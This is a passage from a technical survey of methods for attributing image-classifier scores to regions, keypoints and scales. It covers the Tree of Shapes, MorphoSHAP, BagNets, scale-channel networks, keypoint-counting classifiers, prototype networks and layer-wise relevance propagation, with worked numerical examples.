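| $u<\lambda$, $\lambda$ = 6 to 9 | one component that includes the border | whole image |
| $u\ge\lambda$, $\lambda$ = 3 to 5 | the 8; everything outside the square | B: the single 8; whole image |
| $u\ge\lambda$, $\lambda$ = 6 or 7 | the 8; the three 7s with the 9 | B; C: the 2-by-2 patch |
| $u\ge\lambda$, $\lambda$ = 8 | the 8; the 9 | B; D: the single 9 |
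| $u\ge\lambda$, $\lambda$ = 9 | the 9 | D |

The tree has the whole image at its root and two branches, one in which A contains B and one in which C contains D. *Hierarchical image simplification and segmentation based on Mumford-Shah-salient level line selection* (2016) notes that the tree preserves all the information in the image. To recover the image, one stores a grey value with each shape (5 for the root, 2 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 9 for D) and gives each pixel the value of the smallest shape that contains it. Géraud and colleagues' algorithm builds the tree in time almost proportional to the number of pixels.

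Only the order of the grey values matters, so changing the 9 to 200 leaves every shape as it was. But a difference of a single grey level is enough to create a shape, and noise in a photograph therefore produces many tiny ones. Changing one pixel can also alter the nesting. If one of the eight 2s becomes a 5, the ring has a gap and no longer encloses anything. A then shrinks to seven pixels, and B becomes a direct child of the root instead of lying inside the eye.

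Colour is also difficult to handle because colours have no natural order from dark to bright. A tree built from grey values alone can miss the woodpecker's red stripe, as SIFT can. A published extension combines the shapes of the three colour channels.

### MorphoSHAP's size classes and shape names

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, use these shapes as the regions of an attribution and describe each one in words. A shape's size class depends on its share of the image area:

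| Class | Share of the image | Side of a square of this size, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | under 1% | under 22 pixels |
| S2 | 1–5% | 22–50 |
| S3 | 5–10% | 50–71 |
| S4 | 10–20% | 71–100 |
| S5 | 20–30% | 100–123 |
| S6 | 30–40% | 123–142 |
| S7 | 40–50% | 142–158 |
| S8 | 50% or more | 158 or more |

These classes define scale by region area, and they are least precise for small regions. S1 includes regions from 1 to 501 pixels, so an eye and a speck of noise may receive the same label.

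The program names shapes by applying rules in order. If the narrowest rectangle around a shape is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide, the shape is "elongated". If not, and its circularity exceeds 0.82, it is a "circle". The program then simplifies the outline of any remaining shape and counts the corners. A shape with three corners is a "triangle", one with four is a "rectangle", and one with five or six is a "polygon". All other shapes are "complex". Because the program checks circularity before counting corners, it labels some polygons as circles. With the usual definition of circularity ($4\pi$ times the area, divided by the square of the perimeter), these include a regular hexagon, at 0.91, and an octagonal stop sign, at 0.95.

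For their main experiments, Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced the rules with a small neural network trained on more than 5,000 artificial shapes. They tested both versions on about 500 photographs of German traffic signs, whose true shapes are known. MorphoSHAP extracted and correctly named the sign's shape in 74 percent of cases with the network and in 57 percent with the rules.

The program names the shapes only after extracting them, so the names don't affect the extraction. Prabhakaran and colleagues say the size classes don't affect it either, but elsewhere in their appendix they say that changing the class boundaries alters the size and number of the shapes. Their test supports the second statement, because using eight differently spaced classes more than doubled the running time. The class boundaries therefore probably influence which shapes the program extracts.

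Two other choices limit the result. The program sorts the candidate shapes by area and discards any that have more than 50 percent overlap with those already chosen. This avoids near-duplicates but removes part of the nesting. The program also always keeps pixels outside the chosen shapes visible, which in the small image above means the 27 background pixels. A smooth sky could therefore receive no contribution, as happened with keypoints.

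### Masks from a segmentation model

Segment Anything (2023) is a neural network that outlines objects and their parts in any photograph without naming them. Its masks often match things people would point to, but Rashid and colleagues explain that they don't form a tree, because they can overlap, have no parent-child order, and may not cover the whole image. Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the masks onto the image from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps, then merging neighbouring regions into a tree, but they have not yet built this.

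Existing methods use the masks as a flat list. *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić) combines masks from two versions of Segment Anything and adds one region for all the pixels that neither version covers. This takes 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 60 seconds for the earlier method Explain Any Concept, which estimates Shapley values for the masks. Neither method can split a region further to recover a detail that the segmentation model missed. The masks also reflect what the segmentation model learned about objects, and the classifier may divide the picture differently.

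### Evidence on boundaries and in textures

Superpixels, colour-based partition trees and level sets all place boundaries where colour or brightness changes, so an object's outline lies between two regions instead of inside one. If a classifier recognises a bottle by its outline, hiding either the bottle or the background destroys that evidence, and the attribution has to split it between the two regions. Drawing the boundary more accurately doesn't help, because the outline would still lie between them. XRAI, a superpixel method that Hartley and colleagues discuss, widens each region by 5 pixels to include its edges. The widened regions overlap, so their contributions can't simply be added.

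Evidence smaller than the smallest region still affects that region's contribution, but the attribution can't show where in the region the evidence is. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues set minimum region sizes of 200 or 500 pixels for the cat and dog photographs, and a cat's pupil can easily be smaller than that. They note that smaller regions are harder for people to interpret.

Texture is even harder to handle because it has no outline of its own. A superpixel can cover a patch of fur and receive credit for the patch's whole contribution. The Tree of Shapes breaks the same patch into hundreds of specks, since every hair that is brighter than its surroundings can form a shape. Hiding one speck barely changes the classifier's score, even if the fur as a whole determines it. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that MorphoSHAP may be less effective when a prediction relies mainly on fine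 texture. This is a serious limitation because image classifiers use a lot of fine-scale information.

### Cost, contrast and correspondence

| Construction | Cost | Dependence on colour contrast | What corresponds across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadtree | no segmentation; 16 classifier runs per split | none | position in the frame |
| Superpixels, 2 to 32 regions | five segmentations; 62 runs | strong, balanced against position | nothing |
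| Binary partition tree | one tree per image; runs up to a set limit | strong if built from colour | nothing |
| Tree of Shapes | time almost proportional to the number of pixels, plus the runs | order of grey values, not their difference | size class and shape name, in MorphoSHAP |
| Segment Anything masks | a second neural network, plus the runs | indirect, through what that network learned | nothing, unless someone names the masks |

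Building the regions usually takes little time compared with running the classifier on them. Prabhakaran and colleagues report an average of 0.13 seconds per ImageNet photograph for MorphoSHAP, 0.29 for ShapBPT and 0.82 for Shapley values on SLIC superpixels. MorphoSHAP and the superpixel method had the same limit of 1,024 masked images, so MorphoSHAP is probably faster because it has fewer regions to combine.

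MorphoSHAP's main advantage is that its labels can be compared across images. An "S2 circle" has the same definition in every image, whereas superpixels with the same number in different images are unrelated. This makes it possible to count which labels matter for a class. In satellite images of rivers, for example, the shape with the largest contribution was elongated in 50 percent of cases. Some of these counts are unreliable, however. For street signs, the share of rectangles is 46.2 percent in the appendix's text but 10 percent in its table.

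The labels also describe only geometry, so an S2 circle may be an eye, a wheel or a berry. The classes depend on the share of the image that a region fills. A clock that fills 24 percent of a photograph is in class S5, but the same clock photographed from twice the distance fills 6 percent and is in S3.

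## Models that add up or count local evidence

Most classifiers require a separate attribution method to measure how much each keypoint or region adds to a class score. A few compute the score as a sum, mean or count over local parts, so the calculation gives each part's contribution. The oldest of these work directly on keypoints such as those SIFT detects.

### Visual words with linear weights

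A simple document classifier counts how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs and ignores word order. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes the counterpart for images, which was the most successful approach to large-scale object recognition before deep learning. Its vocabulary consists of visual words, each representing a cluster of similar local descriptors. The program assigns every descriptor in a new image to the closest visual word, counts the words, and passes the counts to a classifier.

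If that classifier is linear, it has one weight $w_{cv}$ for each class $c$ and word $v$. Let $N$ be the number of keypoints, $n_v$ the number that belong to word $v$, and $v(i)$ the word of keypoint $i$. Dividing the counts by $N$ prevents pictures with many keypoints from getting extreme scores, and the class score becomes

$$f_c = b_c+\sum_v w_{cv}\,\frac{n_v}{N} = b_c+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{c,v(i)} .$$

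The second sum regroups the first into one term per keypoint. Each keypoint therefore contributes its word's weight divided by $N$, and $b_c$ is the starting value.

Suppose a detector finds five keypoints in a photograph of a cat on a sofa, and the starting value for "cat" is 0:

| Keypoint | Size in pixels | Visual word | Weight for "cat" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 4 | dark round spot | 4 | 0.8 |
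| Right eye | 4 | dark round spot | 4 | 0.8 |
| Button on a cushion | 4 | dark round spot | 4 | 0.8 |
| Tip of an ear | 8 | pointed corner | 3 | 0.6 |
| Speck on the carpet | 2 | bright speck | −1 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to the score of 2.8. The attribution correctly gives the button the same contribution as an eye, because the classifier can't tell the two apart. The contributions can also be grouped by keypoint size, measured here by the blur at which the detector responded most strongly. Keypoints of size 4 contribute 2.4, those of size 8 contribute 0.6 and those of size 2 contribute −0.2.

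A keypoint's contribution differs from the amount the score would fall without it. If the detector missed the ear, the classifier would average over four keypoints and give a score of 2.75, only 0.05 lower, although the ear contributes 0.6. If it missed the speck, the score would rise by 0.95. This happens because the classifier divides by $N$, so each keypoint reduces the weight of the others. With raw counts, the two quantities are equal.

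The weights are also partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to the weight of "dark round spot" in every class raises all class scores by the same amount, so the label and the probabilities stay the same, but each eye now contributes 1.0 to "cat" instead of 0.8. The difference between a keypoint's contributions to "cat" and to "dog" doesn't change, and it is more useful because it explains why the classifier chose one label over the other.

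All this depends on the classifier being linear. Many systems instead fed the counts into a nonlinear classifier, in which the effect of a word depends on the other words present. Visual-word systems and their extensions, such as Fisher vectors, reached up to 75 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

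### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge keep the linear sum but let a neural network learn the local features. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which they changed some strides and replaced most of the 3-by-3 kernels with 1-by-1 kernels. By the recurrence for receptive fields, a 1-by-1 kernel with stride 1 doesn't widen the field, so each position in the last feature maps depends on a patch of only $q$ by $q$ pixels. They trained versions with $q$ = 9, 17 and 33 on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

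For each patch $p$, the network computes 2,048 features $h_d(p)$. A linear classifier turns them into one score per class, and the class score of the image is the mean of the $P$ patch scores:

$$f_c(I)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P} e_c(p),\qquad e_c(p)=b_c+\sum_{d=1}^{2048} w_{cd}\,h_d(p).$$

Each patch contributes $e_c(p)/P$. The model has no visual words, since its features can take any value. Brendel and Bethge considered adding a vocabulary but saw no benefit for interpretability.

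In a BagNet, only the pixels inside a patch can affect that patch's score. Like a BagNet's overall score, the score of an ordinary ResNet is a sum with one term per position, but the term for the position over a cat's ear may partly reflect a litter box in the corner of the image. Brendel and Bethge object to heat maps based on such terms because it is unclear how positions in the last layer relate to pixels.

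This restriction lowers accuracy less than one might expect. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2 percent of the image, BagNet reaches 87.6 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with the 90.1 percent that Brendel and Bethge report for an ordinary VGG-16. With 17-pixel patches, each covering 0.6 percent, it reaches 80.5 percent, about the level of AlexNet, the network that started the wave of deep learning in 2012. BagNets are slower than a ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink their feature maps less.

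The patch scores can explain individual errors. Both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 mistook a photograph of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple. The BagNet patches with the highest scores for the apple showed the edges of green cucumber pieces, which look like the edge of an apple when seen on their own. Searching for the highest-scoring patches across the whole validation set can also show which features the model associates with a class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, since people often photograph a tench held up as a trophy.

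### What the patch sum settles

Two changes to an image that lie more than $q$ pixels apart never fall into the same patch, so their effects on a BagNet's score add up exactly. For two such changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$,

$$f_c(I)-f_c(I+\delta_1+\delta_2)=\big[f_c(I)-f_c(I+\delta_1)\big]+\big[f_c(I)-f_c(I+\delta_2)\big].$$

A BagNet can add a joint point, like the one for a head together with a body in the earlier example, only if the evidence for both fits into one patch, and then the whole point belongs to that patch. The model therefore ignores how distant parts are arranged. In Brendel and Bethge's example, an image of only five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

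The sum is exact for patches, but it does not extend to pixels, because neighbouring patches overlap. If 33-pixel patches start every 8 pixels, for example, most pixels belong to 16 of them. The network is also nonlinear within each patch, so two details in the same patch can contribute jointly to its score, and dividing that score between them is the original attribution problem within a smaller region. One can draw each patch's score at the patch's centre or spread it evenly over all its pixels. Both maps keep the correct total, but nothing in the model justifies choosing one over the other.

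The same difficulty applies to regions, because many patches cross their borders. Only 27 percent of the 33-pixel patches that touch a square region of 100 by 100 pixels lie completely inside it, compared with 52 percent of 17-pixel patches. Computing the exact contribution of a superpixel or a shape therefore requires deciding how to divide the evidence from patches that cross its border. This is harder for the 33-pixel model, which is the more accurate of the two.

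Brendel and Bethge also tested how much the size of the patch scores matters. They replaced every patch score above a threshold with 1 and every other score with 0, so the model counted patches instead of averaging their scores. With well-chosen thresholds, the top-5 accuracy of BagNet-33 fell by only 3 to 4 points. The predicted label therefore depends mostly on how many patches pass the threshold for each class, with little effect from how far their scores exceed it.

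Each BagNet has a single patch size, so its map doesn't split the model's score among scales. Comparing the maps of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 for the same photograph wouldn't do so either, because these are three separately trained models.

### The same weights at several scales

A scale-channel network does allow that division. It runs several copies of one network side by side on the same image. The copies, or scale channels, share all their learned weights, but the filters of each copy have a different width. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, build these filters from Gaussian derivatives. If $L$ is the layer's input after a blur with standard deviation $\sigma$, and subscripts stand for derivatives, each filter computes

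$$C_0+C_x\,\sigma L_x+C_y\,\sigma L_y+\tfrac12\big(C_{xx}\,\sigma^2L_{xx}+2C_{xy}\,\sigma^2L_{xy}+C_{yy}\,\sigma^2L_{yy}\big).$$

Training determines the six values of $C$. The factors $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ serve the same purpose as the factor $t$ in the normalised Laplacian. Increasing $\sigma$ widens a filter without changing $C$.

Within a channel, $\sigma$ grows by a constant factor from layer to layer, and each channel's $\sigma$ values are $\sqrt2$ times those of the channel before it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Perzanowski and Lindeberg use six channels whose first layers have a $\sigma$ between 0.35 and 2 pixels. If an object appears at twice the size, the response it caused in one channel moves two channels up. This shift is exact for continuous images and approximate for pixel images.

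Each channel produces its own score $f_c^{(i)}$ for every class. If the network averages these scores over its $N$ channels, the class score is

$$f_c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c^{(i)},$$

and each channel contributes $f_c^{(i)}/N$. Scale here means the amount of blur in the channel's first layer. Suppose a fine, a medium and a coarse channel give "dog" scores of 6.0, 5.9 and 1.0. The average is 4.3, of which the fine channel contributes 2.0, the medium one 1.97 and the coarse one 0.33.

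Many scale-channel networks take the maximum instead. The score is then 6.0, all of it attributed to the fine channel. Removing that channel would lower the score only to 5.9, the medium channel's score, and a slight change to the photograph could reverse the order of the two. The attribution is complete, but it doesn't show that the two channels had nearly equal scores. Reporting every channel's score would show this, although under the maximum the scores no longer add up to the class score.

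*Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) tests a third rule on a deeper, 18-layer network. The rule takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the channel scores, a smooth version of the maximum. In the example it gives 6.65, more than any single channel, and this total has no natural division into three parts. This makes attribution harder for the rule that Perzanowski and Lindeberg consider the most reliable of the three.

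The choice of rule had little effect on accuracy when the test and training images were the same size. On CIFAR-10, the 2026 network reached between 92.2 and 92.5 percent with all three rules, up from 85 to 86 percent for the 2024 network with averaging or the maximum. When STL-10 photographs, which are 96 pixels wide, were enlarged to double size, accuracy dropped slightly with averaging but not with the other two rules. The version with additive contributions is therefore nearly as accurate as the others, at least on these small images with ten classes.

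To check whether the channels measure size, Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained networks on images of one size and tested them on copies from half to twice that size. For networks that take the maximum over channels, they counted how often each channel supplied the maximum. For networks that average the channels, they recorded each channel's relative contribution. In both cases the dominant channel shifted in proportion to the size of the images. The pattern was less sharp with averaging, which spreads the contributions over neighbouring channels.

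A channel's score gives little information about location by itself, because its filters become wide in the later layers. Perzanowski and Lindeberg point out that the variances add up for layers that only blur. In the 2024 network for CIFAR-10, with six layers and a growth factor of 1.45, the combined standard deviation is about 3 pixels for the finest channel and 18 pixels for the coarsest, in images 64 pixels wide. These figures are rough because real layers also take derivatives and set negative values to zero, but they suggest that the coarsest channel draws on most of the image.

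If the objects are centered, the network uses each channel's score at the central pixel. Otherwise, it uses each channel's highest score at any position. Averaging these maxima over channels divides the class score into $N$ contributions, each with one position and one scale. These positions are in effect keypoints, one per channel and class, and unlike SIFT keypoints they determine the score. But taking the maximum over positions has the same drawback as taking it over channels, because a second eye with a slightly weaker response contributes nothing to the score.

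Perzanowski and Lindeberg show the maps behind these maxima for five correctly classified STL-10 photographs. For a dog, the responses lay mainly on the head and torso, but the finest of the three channels shown responded to the paw of another dog nearby. For a bird, the medium channel responded to the head and the fine channel to the background. Perzanowski and Lindeberg suggest that the background may help classification, which they could have tested by replacing it. The examples show that one channel can respond to a plausible region while another responds to a very different one, but five chosen images can't show how common this is.

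The last layer of the 2024 design also ends in a function that sets negative values to zero, so a channel can give zero evidence for "dog" but never evidence against it. A carpet could count against "dog" only by raising the scores of other classes.

### Counting matching keypoints

BagNet-33 loses little accuracy when its patch scores are reduced to zeros and ones, which suggests that a classifier could work by counting alone. Keypoint Counting Classifiers do this with the patch vectors, or tokens, of a pretrained vision transformer. Wickstrøm and colleagues compare a new photograph with ten representative examples, or prototypes, of each class and count how many parts match. The method requires no further training of the transformer and no trained classifier on top of it.

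The method first runs the keypoint detector introduced earlier, which groups similar tokens into segments inside a mask of the object. The pretrained models Grounding DINO and Segment Anything supply the mask, and SLIC forms the segments. The token grid is much coarser than the mask, so the method enlarges the grid and shrinks the mask until their resolutions match. Each segment then gets a vector $\mu_i$, the mean of its tokens. The method processes every prototype in the same way, and it can compute their vectors in advance because the prototypes never change.

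In the second step, the method looks for mutual nearest neighbours. A segment $i$ of the new photograph and a segment $j$ of some prototype match if $j$ is the most similar to $i$ among all prototype segments, and $i$ is the most similar to $j$ among all segments of the photograph. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two segments' vectors. To save memory, the search covers only the prototypes most similar to the photograph as a whole. Suppose the photograph shows a fox sparrow. Its beak and the beak in a fox sparrow prototype may be each other's nearest neighbours, so they match. Its wing may be closest to the tail of another bird, but if that tail is closer to the sparrow's own tail, the wing has no match and the method discards it.

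The last step divides the matches among the classes. If $M$ is the set of all matches and $M_c$ contains those with prototypes of class $c$, the score is

$$\hat y_c=\frac{|M_c|}{|M|}.$$

Suppose six of eight segments match a prototype, four for fox sparrows and two for ovenbirds. The class scores are fractions of the six matches rather than logits. Each matching keypoint adds one sixth to the score for its prototype's class, which gives 0.67 for fox sparrow and 0.33 for ovenbird.

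Wickstrøm and colleagues give every match the same weight, so a reader only has to count matches. They acknowledge that some parts, such as an unusual beak, are more informative than others, but weighted matches would be harder to interpret. Equal weights also mean that a keypoint can count against a class only by matching another class.

The shares don't show how many matches there are or how similar the matched segments are. The most similar pair of segments is always a mutual match (barring ties), so the method finds at least one match in any picture. If it is the only one, its class gets a score of 1.0, even if the two segments have little in common. A photograph of a teapot would still be classified as some bird. The number of matches and their similarity should therefore be reported with the score.

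Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the method on CUB200 (200 bird species), Stanford Cars (car models) and Oxford Pets (breeds of cats and dogs). They compared it with KMEx, which assigns a photograph to the class of the single most similar prototype and also needs no training, and with networks that learn prototypes from labelled images. DINOv2 and CLIP are two pretrained transformers that supply the tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent:

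| Classifier | Transformer | CUB200 | Stanford Cars | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint Counting | DINOv2 | 82.2 | 44.8 | 90.0 |
| KMEx | DINOv2 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 94.0 |
| ProtoS-ViT (trained prototypes) | DINOv2 | 85.2 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| Keypoint Counting | CLIP | 57.6 | 64.0 | 75.4 |
| KMEx | CLIP | 61.0 | 68.3 | 75.0 |

On birds, counting comes within 3 points of the trained ProtoS-ViT and beats ProtoPNet, an older trained network that reaches 79.2 percent. It fails on cars, and Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that such fine distinctions still require training on labelled examples. Their results with CLIP complicate this conclusion. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, the same counting rule scores 19 points higher on cars and 25 points lower on birds, so much of the failure on cars comes from DINOv2's tokens. Counting parts instead of comparing whole images also lowers accuracy on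 cars, by 15 points with DINOv2 and about 4 with CLIP.

### How transparent the count is

The result follows from the matches by simple arithmetic, but a match may not mean what the reader thinks it means. Tokens can take up information from the whole picture, so the vector of the "breast" segment may partly encode the head, the posture of the bird or the branch it sits on. The match between two breasts could then depend on something outside both segments. Wickstrøm and colleagues did not test for this. One could do so by pasting the same breast into different pictures and checking whether its match changes.

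The mask makes this harder to notice. It removes all keypoints outside the object, but only after the transformer has processed the whole photograph. If a duck's tokens contain information about the water, that information stays in the duck's segments and can influence the matches, even though the explanation shows only matching body parts. Masking the photograph before the transformer processes it would keep the background out of the tokens, although the transformer might respond oddly to a bird on a blank background.

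Keypoint counting replaces any classifier on top of the transformer with its own rule. The matches faithfully explain that rule's decisions, but they can't explain why an existing classifier, such as a hospital's or a car maker's, gave a certain label, even if it uses the same tokens. The two classifiers may disagree, or may agree for different reasons. BagNets and scale-channel networks have the same limitation, since they are also new models that would have to replace the existing one.

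Wickstrøm and colleagues also built a version that uses a segmentation model to label the parts with text descriptions, and it reached 82.7 percent on CUB200. But a label such as "beak" doesn't show whether colour or shape made the two vectors similar.

### Prototypes at several scales

Other networks also compute a sum, but they learn small parts as prototypes and weight them unequally. *FPN-IAIA-BL*, by Yang, Barnett and colleagues, presents such a network for mammograms (breast X-rays). It classifies the margin of a mass as circumscribed (sharply bounded), indistinct or spiculated (with spikes), an important clue to whether the mass is cancerous. An earlier model, IAIA-BL, used prototypes of a single size, which often covered the entire lesion when only the edge mattered.

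The newer network compares prototypes with feature maps at four levels, from 14 by 14 cells at the coarsest to 56 by 56 at the finest. The designers assign every prototype to one class and one level. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the vector of an actual patch from a training image, so a doctor can look at the patch it came from. If $c_{j,n}$ is the cosine similarity between prototype $j$ and cell $n$ on a map of $\eta$ by $\eta$ cells, the score of the prototype is

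$$s_j=\frac1k\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{top }k} c_{j,n}\;-\;\frac1{\eta^2}\sum_{n} c_{j,n},$$

the mean over the $k$ most similar cells minus the mean over all cells. A last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to the class score. Each prototype's contribution is its weight times $s_j$, and since every prototype has a level, the contributions also add up to one total per level.

Subtracting the overall mean favours features that occur in only a few places. If the best cells have a mean similarity of 0.9 and the whole map has a mean of 0.2, the prototype scores 0.7. If similar tissue is everywhere and the map's mean is 0.8, the same best cells give a score of 0.1. The contribution therefore depends on the entire map, although people usually look only at the bright spot. It is still an exact sum of one term per cell. With a positive weight, each cell outside the top $k$ that has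 positive similarity slightly lowers the contribution.

Yang and colleagues' claim that the explanations of such models are guaranteed to be faithful holds for the weighted sum, but not necessarily for the locations in the mammogram. Before comparing anything, the network enlarges each coarser feature map and adds it to the next finer one, so even a cell on the finest map can carry information from a large part of the image. Brendel and Bethge raise a more general objection to learned prototypes, that two patches with similar vectors need not share anything a person would recognise as similar.

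The levels behaved roughly as intended. Prototypes on the finest map responded to small details and those on the coarsest to large areas, and the second-finest level was best at picking out the relevant parts of the margin. However, the model was less accurate than both IAIA-BL and a VGG-16 without prototypes. Its average area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random case of a class above a random case outside it, was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for each of the others. Since IAIA-BL also uses prototypes, they don't explain the loss by themselves. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the larger network, which is harder to train.

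The training procedure also penalises prototypes that respond outside the areas annotators marked. A response in the right place is therefore partly a result of this penalty, and the evidence behind it may lie elsewhere, because cells can carry information from other parts of the image. Even with the penalty, the prototypes for indistinct margins often responded outside the lesion. Yang and colleagues suspect this happens because healthy breast tissue also has soft boundaries. If they are right, these misplaced responses accurately show that the model has learned to look for soft boundaries whether or not they belong to a mass.

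## Tracing a score back through the layers

A linear classifier on visual-word counts gives every keypoint an exact contribution to the score. More accurate systems lost this property because they transform the image summary before the linear step, and deep networks apply dozens of such transformations. To find a keypoint's share of the score in these models, one has to pass the score backwards through the calculation, using a rule to divide it at each step.

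### Why Fisher vectors have no exact sum

A visual-word count records only which word is closest to each descriptor. A Fisher vector also records how the descriptor differs from its word. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, describe how a program builds one. The vocabulary is a mixture of $K$ Gaussians fitted to descriptors from the training images. Component $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviations $\sigma_k$. A descriptor $l$ belongs to it to a degree $\gamma_k(l)$ between 0 and 1, and adds these numbers to the vector:

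$$\frac{\gamma_k(l)-\pi_k}{\sqrt{\pi_k}},\qquad \frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad \frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{2\pi_k}}\left(\frac{(l-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right).$$

The vector's entries for each component measure how strongly the descriptor belongs to that component, in which direction it deviates from the component's mean, and whether it deviates more than usual. Each of the two measures of deviation has one value for each of the descriptor's $D$ dimensions, so with $K$ components the vector has $K(1+2D)$ entries. With 100 components and 80-dimensional descriptors, that makes 16,100 entries.

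The program then averages these numbers over all descriptors. If a linear classifier used the average $x$ directly, its score would still be a sum with one term per keypoint. But classification works better after two more steps. The program replaces each entry by the square root of its size, keeping the sign, and scales the whole vector to length 1. Entry $d$ becomes

$$\phi_d(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_d)\sqrt{\frac{|x_d|}{\sum_e |x_e|}}\,.$$

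Ignoring the averaging and scaling, suppose an ear adds 9 to one entry and an eye adds 16. The entry is 25 and its square root is 5, but the square roots of 9 and 16 add up to 7. The scaling also makes the entries depend on one another, so a cushion button that increases one entry shrinks all the others, including those that only the cat affects.

### Dividing the score step by step

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a general procedure for non-linear classifiers, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of the last step. It then divides each of these amounts, called relevances, among the inputs of the step before, and continues down to the pixels. The relevances should add up to the score at every step.

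For a Fisher vector, the first step is simple because the classifier is linear. Entry $d$ receives $R_d=w_d\,\phi_d(x)+b/M$, where $w_d$ is its weight, $b$ the classifier's constant and $M$ the number of entries. The second step divides $R_d$ among the descriptors in proportion to the amounts $m_d(l)$ that they added to the entry:

$$R_l=\sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l')}\,.$$

In the example, with a weight of 1 and no constant, the ear receives 9/25 of 5, or 1.8, and the eye receives 3.2. The last step spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels it covers.

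The classifier does not require the proportional split. Removing the ear would lower the entry from 5 to 4, a loss of 1, but the split assigns the ear 1.8.

The split also becomes unstable when descriptors cancel out. If one descriptor adds 1 to an entry and another adds −0.9, the entry is only 0.1, and the two receive 10 times and −9 times its relevance. A stabiliser $\varepsilon$, which increases the size of the denominator, prevents this. With $\varepsilon=0.9$, the factors become 1 and −0.9, but they add up to 0.1, so nine tenths of the relevance disappears. *Analyzing Classifiers* reports the best Fisher vector maps with $\varepsilon=100$, judged by how quickly the score fell when the highest-ranked regions were disturbed first. Such a map can rank regions well, but its values no longer add up to the score. (The paper also tried dividing by absolute amounts, which preserves the total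 but ignores whether a descriptor raised or lowered the entry.)

LRP also works for visual-word systems with nonlinear classifiers. With a histogram intersection kernel, which compares two images by taking the smaller of their counts for each word, the score is still a sum over words, so the first step is exact. For a Gaussian kernel, Bach and colleagues use a linear approximation around a point where the classifier's output is zero, so the contributions only approximately add up to the score.

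### The rule for a neural network

In a neural network, unit $i$ with value $x_i$ adds $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. If $z_j$ is the total input of unit $j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

Take two input features, an ear with value 3 and an eye with value 1, and two hidden units. Unit A adds the features and gets 4. Unit B subtracts the eye from the ear and gets 2. Both values are positive, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. The score for "cat" is twice A minus B, which is 6:

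| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to divide | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Ear | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Eye | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The eye receives a positive share from B because it weakens B, which counts against "cat". The total stays at 6 only because these units have no bias, the constant that most network units add to their input. If a bias supplies 1 of a total input of 5, the basic rule assigns a fifth of the unit's relevance to the bias, which has no location in the image. One can leave that share with the bias or spread it over the inputs.

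Another common rule treats positive and negative inputs separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) writes it with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Leaving out biases and the stabiliser, it is

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,$$

where $z_{ij}^{+}$ and $z_{ij}^{-}$ are the sizes of the positive and negative inputs. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the ear receives 4 and the eye 2, again a total of 6. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, unit B sends −4 to the ear and 2 to the eye, which preserves its −2. But unit A has no negative inputs, so it would pass on 16 instead of 8. For this choice, the total is therefore safe only if every unit has inputs of both signs.

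Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation doesn't determine a unique result or guarantee a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For terms of 5 and −2, this gives about 2.1 and 0.9, so a carpet that lowered the score appears as evidence for the cat. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and users often combine several. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, uses the stabilised rule in the final, fully connected layer and the $\alpha\beta$-rule in the convolutional layers.

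### Stopping at different depths

Spreading a descriptor's relevance evenly over its pixels limits the detail in the map. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues trained a visual-word classifier to detect polygons among circles. Pixels near polygons received positive values and pixels near circles negative ones, but the values extended into the blank space around the shapes. The larger SIFT descriptors covered 36 by 36 pixels.

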